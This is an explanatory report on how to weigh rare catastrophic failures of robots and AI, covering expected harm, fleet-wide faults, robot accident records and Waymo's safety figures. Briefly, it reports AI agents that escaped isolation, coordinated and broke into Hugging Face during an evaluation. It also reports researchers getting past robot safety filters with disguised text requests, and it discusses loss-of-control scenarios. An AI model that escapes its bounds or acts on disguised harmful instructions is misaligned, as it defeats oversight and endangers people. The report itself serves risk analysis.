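# How to weigh rare catastrophic failures of robots and AI when judging whether AI benefits society

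## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Robots weld cars, move goods around warehouses and assist surgeons, and general-purpose AI systems write software and answer medical questions. These machines do much good and some routine harm. They also carry a small chance of disaster, such as a fault that injures many people at once or an AI system that nobody can stop. Anyone judging whether the technology benefits society has to weigh that small chance against its other effects, and people disagree about how.

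Two hypothetical machines show the difficulty. The steady machine kills one person every year. The disaster machine has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 1,000 people, and otherwise kills nobody. Over a very long run, both kill an average of one person a year, but they differ in most other ways.

| | Steady machine | Disaster machine |
|---|---|---|
| Average deaths per year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a year without deaths | 0 | 99.9% |
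| Chance of 50 years without deaths | 0 | about 95% |
| Deaths in the worst year | 1 | 1,000 |

The disaster machine has a 0.999 chance of getting through each year without a disaster, so its chance of getting through fifty years is 0.999^50, or about 95%. By then it will most likely have killed no one, while the steady machine will have killed fifty people.

Many people would judge one accident that kills many people differently from the same number of separate deaths, but they do not agree on which is worse. Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, wrote in its public guide *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) that people take the single event more seriously. Surveys mostly point the other way. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (2016), the economists Rheinberger and Treich tabulated 19 results from studies that asked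 people to choose between such risks. People leaned towards accepting the rare large accident in 13 of them and against it in three, and the other three were mixed. In one of the studies, Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people about accidents on the London Underground. Of these, 67% thought 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents worse than the same number in a single accident, and 20% thought the single accident worse. The choices in all these studies were hypothetical and most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, so they are weak evidence about larger disasters.

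Either preference can be reasonable. Rheinberger and Treich quote a case from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a family of four must fly and has four aircraft to choose from, one of them defective, though nobody knows which. Each person's chance of survival is the same however the family splits up, but if they all take the same plane, there is almost no chance that some of them will be left to mourn the others. The US President and Vice President, by contrast, travel separately because the country wants at least one of them alive. The question for the rest of this report is whether society *should* weigh the disaster machine more heavily than the steady one, less heavily or the same.

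### Probability, severity, exposure and expected harm

In everyday speech, "risk" can mean either how likely a harm is or how bad it would be. In an example from HSE, someone who sees a horse gallop at a high fence and says "that's risky" may mean only that a fall would be nasty, not that one is likely. An assessment has to keep the two meanings separate. Probability is how likely a stated event is, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). Severity is how much harm the event does if it happens. Deaths are the simplest measure of severity, but injuries and property damage also count. The international safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard as a guide for the most advanced AI systems.

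A failure probability means little without a stated exposure, which is the amount of use over which an analyst counts failures, such as miles, robot-hours or years of a whole fleet's operation. Suppose a type of warehouse robot kills someone once in every ten million hours of work. One robot working 5,000 hours a year would cause a death about once in 2,000 years, and its owner could reasonably call it safe. A fleet of 100,000 would work 500 million hours and cause about fifty deaths every year. HSE applied the same reasoning to reactors, holding that the risk from the whole family of plants matters because any plant in a programme could be the source of a major accident.

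Expected harm is the probability of each possible failure multiplied by the harm it would do, summed over all the possible failures. (HSE calls this "detriment".) For the disaster machine the sum has one term, 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 death a year. Another machine might have two ways to fail, with a 1 in 10 chance each year of killing two people and a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 5,000. Its expected harm is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 deaths a year, and most of that comes from the rarer accident, which its operators will probably never see.

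In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, the risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick (1981) preferred to define a risk not by this number but by the answers to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answers form a list of scenarios, each with its probability and damage. From the list one can draw a curve showing the chance of at least one death, at least ten, at least a thousand. For the steady machine, one death is certain and more than one is impossible, while for the disaster machine the chance is 1 in 1,000 at every point up to 1,000 deaths. Multiplying probability by damage loses this difference, and so treats a rare large accident and a frequent small one as the same thing. Kaplan and Garrick thought they were clearly different.

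Summarizing possible harms as a single number, expected harm, loses information. Showing that the lost information should change anyone's decision takes a separate argument. Until someone makes that argument, the sensible course is to calculate expected harm and keep the list of possible harms and probabilities behind it.

### Risk to one person and risk to society

Individual risk is the yearly chance that a hazard kills a given person. Societal risk is the yearly chance of an accident that kills many people at once. The two machines can pose the same individual risk but different societal risks. Suppose that ten million people live within reach of either machine and share the danger equally. Each of them then has a 1 in 10 million chance of dying from it in a given year, whichever machine it is. HSE gives the same figure for death by lightning, a risk most people ignore. Someone thinking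 only of their own survival therefore has no reason to prefer one machine to the other.

Suppose instead that 1,000 people, all living next door, bear the whole danger. Expected harm is still one death a year, but each neighbour's annual risk has risen to 1 in 1,000, about what HSE gives for high-risk groups of workers in industries such as mining. So expected harm alone doesn't show how few people bear a danger, or how many it might kill together.

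HSE also had a reason to think that large accidents are worse than their death tolls alone. The Chernobyl disaster killed people, disrupted a region, destroyed a power plant and spread fear across borders, and accidents on that scale raise questions of public accountability that individual deaths do not. This is a good reason to object to the disaster machine, but not to reject expected harm as a measure. Someone who argues this way is saying that the accident is worse than 1,000 deaths. If so, the extra damage should be included in the calculation, which gives the disaster machine a higher expected harm than the other machine.

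### Malfunction and loss of control

The popular phrase "rogue robot" covers two different events. In a malfunction, a machine does something its makers did not intend because hardware, software or a learned controller fails. For example, a robot arm with a broken sensor might swing into a worker, but someone can still stop it by pressing the stop button. In a loss of control, people can no longer stop or correct an AI system that is acting against their intentions.

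"Loss of control" has no settled definition. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) class both events as "risks from malfunctions" but treat them separately. They reserve "loss of control" for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This can happen only if a system has abilities that could defeat human control, it tends to use them that way, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity. The swinging robot arm meets none of these conditions. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) use a looser definition, which requires only that human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI and that unintended, potentially catastrophic consequences follow.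 They want governments to agree on a shared definition.

The AI safety organisation Apollo Research found existing definitions of loss of control so varied that it turned to scenarios instead. For *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), it reviewed 130 works, extracted 12 concrete scenarios and compared them by how much harm they did and how hard that harm would be to interrupt. It then distinguished three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" does some damage but falls short of a national emergency. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control means human extinction. The probability of loss of control therefore depends on which degree the speaker has in mind.

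A malfunction can also lead to a loss of control, because "malfunction" describes how a failure starts and "loss of control" means that people can't end it. Apollo Research allows that a "pure malfunction", with no misdirected goal behind it, could cause a loss of control if the system already had enough access and authority.

The distinction matters because the evidence for each kind of failure is very different. Analysts can count ordinary failures, and AI failures such as medical misdiagnoses have already caused harm. The most severe loss of control has no past cases to count, and there is no obvious limit to how many people it could harm. Experts therefore disagree about it. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find outcomes as extreme as extinction plausible, while others think that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous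 behaviour in time.

### What a societal assessment compares

A societal assessment is a judgement of whether a technology leaves society better or worse off, counting the harms and benefits to everyone it affects. Regulators make such judgements when they license a plant or a product, and economists make them by adding up costs and benefits. Companies make narrower judgements when they decide what to release. Voters also assess technologies for society, less formally, through the representatives they choose.

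These people are doing different jobs. In the standard process that Ziosi and colleagues describe, an organisation plans, identifies risks, analyses them, evaluates them against criteria set at the start, and reduces them until they are acceptable. None of these five stages involves comparing the world with the product to the world without it. HSE gave its best estimate of the nuclear risks but left Parliament and the public to weigh them against the benefits. It reasoned that big projects move risk around among people who did not choose it. For example, a dam endangers those who live below it and supplies many who live far away.

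Judging whether a technology benefits society requires something to compare it with. Kaplan and Garrick argue that no risk is acceptable in isolation, because a rational person takes on a risk only for the benefits that come with it. Even then, the risk is unacceptable if the same benefit is available with less danger. So the comparison is between the world with the technology and what people would realistically do without it. People die under the alternative too. If a society does not build nuclear plants, it may burn more coal, and HSE wanted to compare the expected harm of fossil fuels with that of nuclear power.

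The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer gave a grimmer example in BASF's company magazine. The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed 256 passengers aboard the hijacked aircraft. Many frightened people then drove instead of flying, and so faced the dangers of the road. In 2002 road deaths rose by 1,600, or about 4%. A single year's rise can have several causes, so the share due to fear of flying is uncertain.

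Whether a machine counts as beneficial can depend on what it is compared with, even when its own risks stay the same. Suppose the disaster machine would replace manual work that kills three people a year. It would cause two fewer expected deaths a year than the manual work. It would cause one more than an imaginary world in which the work gets done and nobody dies, and 0.9 more than a redesigned machine with a 1 in 10,000 chance of the same disaster. The imaginary world is the wrong comparison because nobody can choose it. Enthusiasts tend to leave out the redesigned machine, but if somebody could build it at reasonable cost, being safer than the manual work is not enough to justify the original.

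### Two opposite mistakes

One common mistake is to treat an unlikely event as impossible. HSE wrote that however remote a risk may be, "it could just turn up". After fifty years with the disaster machine and no disaster, almost anyone would be tempted to forget this. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Rheinberger and Treich discuss, imagined a government facing three problems. The first is certain to kill 200 people, the second has a 50% chance of killing 400, and the third has a one in a million chance of killing 200 million. Each has an expected death toll of 200. Sunstein would deal with the threat to 200 million first, but he feared that many decision-makers would deal with it last, because people often neglect harms that are very large and very improbable.

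The opposite mistake is to reject a technology just because its risk is not zero. Kaplan and Garrick observed that more safeguards can make a risk as small as we like, but never zero. If we refused anything that might end in disaster, we would therefore have to refuse every option, including carrying on as before. They also argued that the incompleteness of any list of accident scenarios is not by itself a reason to reject nuclear reactors, because the list for whatever replaces them will be incomplete too.

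That reply works against incompleteness in general, but it is weaker when one option is much less familiar than the other. After a century of driving, people know most of the ways in which road traffic kills. They have had far less time to learn how a new kind of AI system fails, so their list of its failures probably has larger gaps. This is a reason to assign the unknown failures a higher probability, which must still be weighed along with everything else.

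Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society open to serious harm. They can address this by estimating the chance of disaster, as a number or at least a range, and using that estimate throughout the assessment.

The steps have a fixed order, and the first is to describe the failure, including how many machines it could affect at once. The next steps are to estimate its probability, put the harms and benefits on one scale, and decide how much weight to give a very small probability. The last steps are to compare the result with whatever limit society has set, and to ask who bears the risk and whether they accept it.

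## Stating the failure: what goes wrong, how many machines at once, and what has happened so far

Estimating the probability of a failure requires first saying what the failure is. *Beware of robots!* (The Press, New Zealand, June 1982) reported that a robot in a Japanese car factory "went beserk recently and killed a man". It did not name the man or the factory, or give a cause. "Going berserk" could mean that a cable snapped, that a programmer made a mistake, or that the robot followed its program exactly while a man stood in the way. These events have different probabilities and remedies.

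A description that someone can use for an estimate answers five questions:

- What sets the failure off?
- What does the machine then do that hurts someone?
- How many people are within its reach?
- How many other machines share the fault?
- Can anyone stop it, and how quickly?

The newspaper may have meant Kenji Urada, a 37-year-old maintenance worker who died at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi in July 1981. Urada jumped a safety fence to check a faulty robot and apparently switched it on by accident. The robot pinned him against another machine. He was the only person within reach. Opening the fence would have cut the power, but his colleagues did not know this and could not stop the robot in time (Posch, 2026, *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*). After the accident, the plant put man-high fences around its two other robots.

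Once the accident has a description like this, an analyst can split its probability into parts. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that workers enter a robot's area 20 times a year without cutting the power, that the robot starts up on 1 in 1,000 of these visits, and that half of these start-ups kill the worker. The expected number of deaths is 20 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.01 a year, or one per century for each robot. The parts also show where to intervene. For example, if workers cut the power before 90% of these visits, expected deaths would fall by 90%.

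### A single fault in one machine

In the simplest failures, a part breaks or a sensor gives a wrong signal, and the machine acts on it. A traditional industrial robot repeats a programmed movement and, as Posch explains, swings through whatever is in its path unless someone has added safeguards. In one American case, an accidentally tripped light sensor started a robotic platform, which struck and killed a worker. Failures like this usually threaten one or two people, involve one machine and end when someone cuts the power.

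Often the initial fault is harmless by itself, and the accident happens when a person goes in to deal with it. Robert Williams, the first person known to have been killed by a robot, died this way in January 1979 at Ford's casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. One-ton vehicles with mechanical arms fetched castings from a tall storage rack there. By most accounts the system was giving wrong inventory readings, so Williams climbed into the rack to fetch parts by hand. One of the vehicles was still running and crushed him. It kept working, and nobody found him for half an hour.

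Accounts of even this famous case differ. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, Williams went into the rack because retrieval was slow. The appeal judge Sullivan wrote that Williams went in to investigate a malfunction, and dated the death to January 26. Either way, the vehicle that killed Williams seems to have been doing its normal job. The family complained that it had no safety mechanism, not even a warning noise, and a jury ordered the manufacturer to pay them $10 million.

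Later deaths followed the same pattern. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths in 26 years, or about 1.6 a year. Layne, a researcher at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), searched the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless" and then read every match. In 32 of the deaths, a robot hit the worker while moving under its own power. At least 24 happened during maintenance, often while someone was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Most of the machines seem to have been traditional industrial robots, so the count is evidence about heavy machinery and only weak evidence about AI.

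Officials have disagreed about whether to blame people or robots for accidents. In 1985 the International Labour Organization attributed most robot accidents to human error (Los Angeles Times, *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns*). Two years later a Japanese official counted ten deaths in nine years and said that six followed unexpected movements, such as a robot turning left instead of right (Los Angeles Times, *Japan Workers Killed by Industrial Robots*). Both can be true, because an unexpected movement kills only if somebody is close enough. Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2012) found that accidents in Japan most commonly happened after people entered a robot's working area for maintenance or inspection. Every robot needs maintenance, so people will predictably enter these areas, and an estimate of robot risk that excludes the resulting accidents as "human error" will be too low.

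Single faults do limited damage. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) counted 77 robot accidents in severe-injury reports that US employers filed between 2015 and 2022. The accidents caused 93 injuries, or about 1.2 each, and nothing in the figures resembles a disaster that kills many people. Stationary robots mostly amputated fingers or broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile ones mostly broke legs and feet.

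### A motion controller that goes unstable

To keep a humanoid robot balanced, its controller measures how far the body is leaning and drives the motors to push it back, many times a second. If the push is too strong, the body swings past upright and leans further the other way, which causes an even stronger push.

A simplified calculation shows how quickly a robot's tilt can grow when its corrections are too strong. Suppose each correction moves the body back by *k* times its current tilt, so that the new tilt is (1 − *k*) times the old one. With *k* = 0.5, a tilt of one degree shrinks to half a degree and then a quarter. With *k* = 2.5, the same tilt becomes −1.5 degrees, then 2.25, then about −3.4, and by the tenth correction it is over 50 degrees. At 100 corrections a second, that takes a tenth of a second. A real robot would hit the limits of its joints first, and a bystander would see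 it thrash. Late sensor readings can have the same effect.

In 2025 an H1, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree, began to flail its arms while hanging from a frame for tests in a Chinese factory. Two engineers dodged the blows, one of them switched it off, and nobody was injured. A video of the incident went viral and some commentators saw aggression in it, but *Malfunction*, a report by the German technology news service heise, gives a coding error as the probable cause. A controller designed for a robot standing on its feet could well become unstable when the robot is hanging in the air, though that is only a guess about this case.

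Something similar happened in April 2026 at a university in Xi'an, where a dancing humanoid grabbed a student on stage and staff pulled it away. The student was unhurt. *Humanoid Robot Grabs Student in China, Fueling Public Demo Safety Concerns* (Ticong, 2026) reports conflicting explanations. A university staff member blamed the AI program, while the robot's supplier blamed radio interference from drones. Gao Huan, a robotics expert at another university, suspected a fault in motion control or too few safeguards on site, and rejected the idea that the robot had any "independent awareness". Gao thought it more important to ask why the robot could still reach a person after it began behaving abnormally.

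When people say that a robot has "gone rogue", they are usually describing one machine whose movements went wrong for a few seconds until someone switched it off or dragged it away. When a cause has been given, it has been a fault in the controller, the code or the signal. This report classes these incidents as malfunctions, not losses of control.

Some of the best-known videos show no injuries. *Humanoid robot crashes after Beijing sprint* (Mullick, 2026) reports that a Unitree H1 veered off course and crashed while sprinting in Beijing in August 2026. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) describes what seems to be the same crash, in which a robot training for a competition hit a wall, fell on its back and gave off sparks. Other humanoids also malfunctioned in Beijing that month, and the only recorded harm is property damage.

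The case in Chengdu is more serious but less well documented. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) compiles a public database of AI incidents from news stories. Its entry *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* describes a robot that malfunctioned at a demonstration and hit and injured an elderly spectator. The summary is AI-generated and doesn't specify the type of injury or the cause of the collision, so the injury is best treated as reported but not yet confirmed.

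A robot can also hurt someone without malfunctioning. In June 2026 a humanoid kicked a small child in the stomach at a public show in China. Engineers quoted in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) said it was working "as intended". *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* (Kowal, 2026), a Polish report, adds that the robot was giving a martial-arts display, the kick was accidental and the incident ended well. If the engineers are right, the cause was a child standing within range of a programmed kick. A count limited to malfunctions would miss both this case and Williams.

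Few injuries from humanoid robots have been recorded so far, but few humanoids have worked among the public. A lawsuit in the United States alleges that they can hit very hard. Robert Gruendel, formerly head of product safety at the robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California on November 21, 2025. He claims that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025). His complaint alleges that the company's own impact tests produced more than double the force needed to break an adult skull (Robotics and Automation News, 2025). It also alleges that a robot malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee. Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance (Ngo, *Engineer says he was fired*, 2025). Even if all true, Gruendel's allegations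 show how badly such a robot could hurt someone, but not how often it would.

### A language-model robot that carries out a harmful instruction

Some newer robots use a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to decide what to do. If someone tells such a robot to clean up a spill in the kitchen, the model has to work out what the person wants and make a plan for that room. Other software then turns the plan into movements. In this class of failure, the model produces a harmful plan and the rest of the robot, which may be working perfectly, carries it out.

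Sometimes the instruction is harmless but the model gets the situation wrong. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, gives the example of pouring from a kettle. The same movement can fill a mug or scald a child's hand, so engineers can't make the robot safe by forbidding the movement.

Sometimes a person deliberately makes a robot act dangerously. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) describes tests in which Barez and colleagues in the United States used text alone to get a range of robots to do hazardous things. The safety filters blocked plainly malicious commands but failed when the researchers disguised their requests. Barez gives no failure rates, so the tests show that such attacks can work, but not how often they would.

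A failure rate from ordinary use would not be enough either, because an attacker, unlike a worn bearing, looks for the moment when a failure will do the most damage. If a disguised request gets through once in 100 attempts, someone who makes 300 independent attempts has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of succeeding at least once. The description of the failure therefore has to include who is giving the instructions and how many attempts they can make.

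A description of the failure also has to include what would stop the robot if the model were wrong. Barez wants safeguards that do not depend on the model's judgement, such as zones around people that the arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake. A working brake lets someone stop the robot when it carries out a harmful plan. If the only safeguard is the model that produced the plan, one error can both start the harm and defeat the protection against it.

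### One fault in many machines

In a common-cause failure, one fault makes many machines fail together. A company might send a bad software update to its whole fleet, or an intruder might take over the server that sends all the robots their instructions. Robots that run the same language model also share its weaknesses, so a disguised request that works on one will probably work on the others.

Suppose a company has 10,000 robots, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a dangerous failure. The company should expect one failure a year on average, but a typical year will look different depending on whether the robots fail separately or together.

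| | Separate faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a year without failures | about 37% | 99.99% |
| Chance of ten or more failures in a year | about 1 in 9 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Robots that fail in the worst plausible year | a handful | 10,000 |

A fleet resembles the steady machine if its robots have separate faults and the disaster machine if they all share one fault. Testing a single robot cannot show which kind of fleet it belongs to, because each robot has the same chance of failing in both.

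Real fleets have both separate and shared faults, and even a small shared part accounts for most of the risk of a large accident. If only 1% of each robot's failure probability comes from a shared fault, the whole fleet has a 1 in a million chance per year of failing at once. This adds almost nothing to the average number of failures, but it makes a failure of all 10,000 robots about nine times as likely as ten or more failures from separate faults in a year.

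Machines can share a fault without failing at the same moment. If every robot of one model falls over on wet tiles, the falls will be spread over months, and after the first few the maker can warn owners or repair the software. If a faulty update takes effect on every robot at midnight, the maker has no early failures to learn from. The description of a failure should therefore include what triggers the fault and whether the trigger reaches all the machines at once. If a company with 10,000 robots updates 100 of them and waits a week before updating the rest, it cuts the number that can fail together from 10,000 to 100, provided the fault appears within the week, although the fault itself is no less likely.

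Stopping a fleet is also harder than stopping one robot, which an engineer can do by pressing its stop button. Stopping 10,000 robots in 10,000 homes requires either a remote stop or an owner within reach of each one. The fault may also disable the remote stop if it uses the same network as the faulty update.

None of the robot incidents described above was a fleet-wide failure. This is only weakly reassuring, because most involved single machines in tests or at shows, where a fleet-wide failure could not have occurred. Research has also focused on other risks. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025 and found that most dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls, while fewer dealt with cybersecurity.

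The clearest recent case of many AI systems exceeding their bounds together involved software, not robots. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, by the evaluator METR (August 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

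### How news reports and incident databases mislead

Most of what the public knows about robot failures comes from short videos and articles about them. After the Beijing crash, Jack Williams (2026) wrote in the headline of *Humanoid robot loses control during the race* that the robot "crashes and explodes". The article's opening repeats the claim of an explosion, but its description of the video mentions only a test run and sparks. Readers may also confuse the phrase "loses control" with the far more serious loss of human control over AI.

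Details can change when one outlet copies another. Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025), a repost of a CNBC report, quotes the complaint's claim that the robot cut a gash a quarter of an inch deep in the refrigerator door. Futurism gave the same depth. Robotics and Automation News cited Futurism but gave the depth as three-quarters of an inch. Anyone who used that figure to estimate the force of the blow would have started with a depth three times the one in the complaint.

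A database built from such articles repeats their mistakes and can add new ones. The OECD's entry on the suspended H1, *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing*, classes the event as an "incident", although the robot hurt nobody. It also describes the crane as collapsing, whereas heise reports that the suspension device slipped out of position. The Chengdu entry combines the spectator's injury with a different robot's fall on stage in Shenzhen. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* puts several malfunctions into one entry. The OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025) records allegations and is dated three days before Gruendel filed the suit. An entry may therefore represent one injury, several crashes or an untested claim, so the number of entries is not the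 number of injuries.

Such databases are still useful for discovering what kinds of failure occur, but they are poor evidence of how often, because an event has to attract attention to be included. Malfunctions in development seldom become public, according to heise. A warehouse accident that breaks someone's foot may go unreported, while a spectacular crash that harms nobody gets dozens of articles. More entries in a given year might mean more failures, more robots or more people filming robots.

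Official statistics avoid the problem of publicity, but it is hard to decide what they should count. Layne points out that there is no agreed definition of a robot, and the US system for coding injuries had no separate category for robots. Layne used a keyword search and thinks the total of 41 deaths is probably too low. An earlier search of the same database by Layne's institute, NIOSH, found 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, according to the trade magazine ISHN. That is 20 more deaths in two fewer years. Layne excluded cases in which "robot" only described part of the victim's job, which may explain some of the gap.

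Comparing countries is even harder. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 accidents that injured robot operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, compared with 77 in the American study. The American study covered fewer years and only severe injuries, so the figures do not show that Korean robots are more dangerous.

The American death count also stops in 2017, before language models ran robots. NIOSH's *Robotics in the Workplace* (2024), a web page updated in October 2026, still cites that count.

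## Estimating the probability from a record of use

The simplest way to estimate a failure's probability is to count how often it has happened and divide by the amount of use. If a type of robot has injured 20 people in 10 million hours of work, the estimate is two injuries per million hours. For a failure that has never happened, the same division gives zero, which is almost certainly too low. But a clean record still limits how high the probability can plausibly be, and the limit is easy to calculate.

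### The rule of three

Suppose a machine has the same probability *p* of failing on every trial, where a trial might be a day or a mile, and that no trial affects any other. Its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is large, a long clean record would take extraordinary luck. Statisticians commonly draw the line at 5%, and look for the value of *p* that would give a clean record exactly that chance:

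(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a robot has worked for n days without injuring anyone, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on its chance of injuring someone each day. After 1,000 days the bound is 3 in 1,000, though the true chance may be far lower. The rule gives a slightly high bound for short records. After ten trials without an injury, it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

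Someone who knew only that the disaster machine had run for fifty years without a death could conclude that its yearly chance of disaster was below about 6%. The true chance is 1 in 1,000, which is sixty times smaller, but fifty years is too short a record to establish that.

### How many miles a driverless car needs

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet's death rate is no higher, the fleet must drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a death. A hundred test cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. By then, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years.

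Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could prove its cars safe by test-driving them before selling rides. Since then, the miles have come from paid rides. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, passed 100 million miles without a human driver in July 2025 and had driven 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. At its pace of more than four million miles a week, it would have reached 275 million in early July.

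The 275 million figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths. After a death, the fleet has to drive further to support the same claim, because a larger number replaces the 3 in the rule of three.

| Deaths so far | Number that replaces 3 | Miles needed to match 1.09 deaths per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.8 | 711 million |

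### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo compares its crashes with those that human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same areas. It publishes the percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided, and the approximate counts below are calculated from those figures. The intervals are calculated from the counts using the exact Poisson method, which is standard for rare events. They don't include uncertainty in the human rate.

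| Outcome, to June 2026 | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The previous release, Waymo (2026), covered more than 220 million miles through the end of March and reported 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than expected, about 3 instead of 50. The small improvement since then seems to come from another 50 million miles with no further crashes of that kind.

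Waymo also reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists. The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. They had 88 in front-to-rear collisions, which include those where another driver hits a Waymo from behind, compared with an expected 169 for human drivers.

The human figures come from police crash records and traffic counts in the places where Waymo operates. They cover passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. Because crash rates vary within a city, Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes to allow for the 32% that drivers never report to the police. It doesn't adjust the figures for crashes that caused serious injuries or where an airbag deployed, which if anything makes human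 drivers look safer than they are.

This comparison has two weaknesses. The first is that a Waymo sometimes travels empty, so there are fewer people inside to hurt. That cannot explain much of the result, because airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off airbags fell by a similar proportion. The second is that the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, accounted for old cars by comparing Waymo's insurance claims with those of drivers of recent models. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of newer cars, and 92% fewer than drivers in general. No comparable figure exists for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

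Results for single cities need more caution. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for Atlanta, where it had none in 8.6 million miles. By the rule of three, its true rate there could still be as high as 0.35 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22.

Much of this evidence comes from Waymo or its partners, and Quartz noted in July 2026 that critics have asked for more independent studies. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, published one that month. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers removed duplicate records and events that were not real crashes, then judged which of the rest an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. It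 had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, almost the same reduction as Waymo's own figure.

Waymo's advantage was much smaller in San Francisco, at 35%, and in Austin its crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, though on few miles. These figures include crashes that hurt nobody, so they do not contradict Waymo's results on injuries. The study relied on Waymo for the number of miles. Other companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, so IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox but could not determine whether either was safe.

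### What the record cannot yet say about deaths

At the 2013 national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's cars were as deadly as human drivers, they would still have about a 5% chance of killing nobody over those miles. Even a record of no deaths would therefore barely count as evidence that they are safer.

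The figure of three deaths is rough. The national rate includes freeways, country roads and motorcycles, while Waymo's data covers city streets. Even among Waymo's cities, the human rate of serious-injury crashes is four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. The two sources also count crashes differently. When two human drivers collide and one dies, the national rate counts one death over the miles of both cars, whereas Waymo counts every crash involving one of its cars, whoever caused it. The human figure would be higher than three if it were counted Waymo's way.

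Waymo says it does not report fatal crashes separately because it has not driven far enough to detect a significant difference. Its category of serious injury or death contains about three crashes, so at most about three were fatal, not counting any for which it could not get a police report. With no fatal crashes, the record would barely meet the usual standard of evidence that Waymo is safer than the human average, and with three it would look no better than that average.

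The large drop in serious injuries makes a drop in deaths likely. Waymo has further evidence from simulations in which it reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids the mistakes people make, but crashes between human drivers cannot include mistakes that only software makes.

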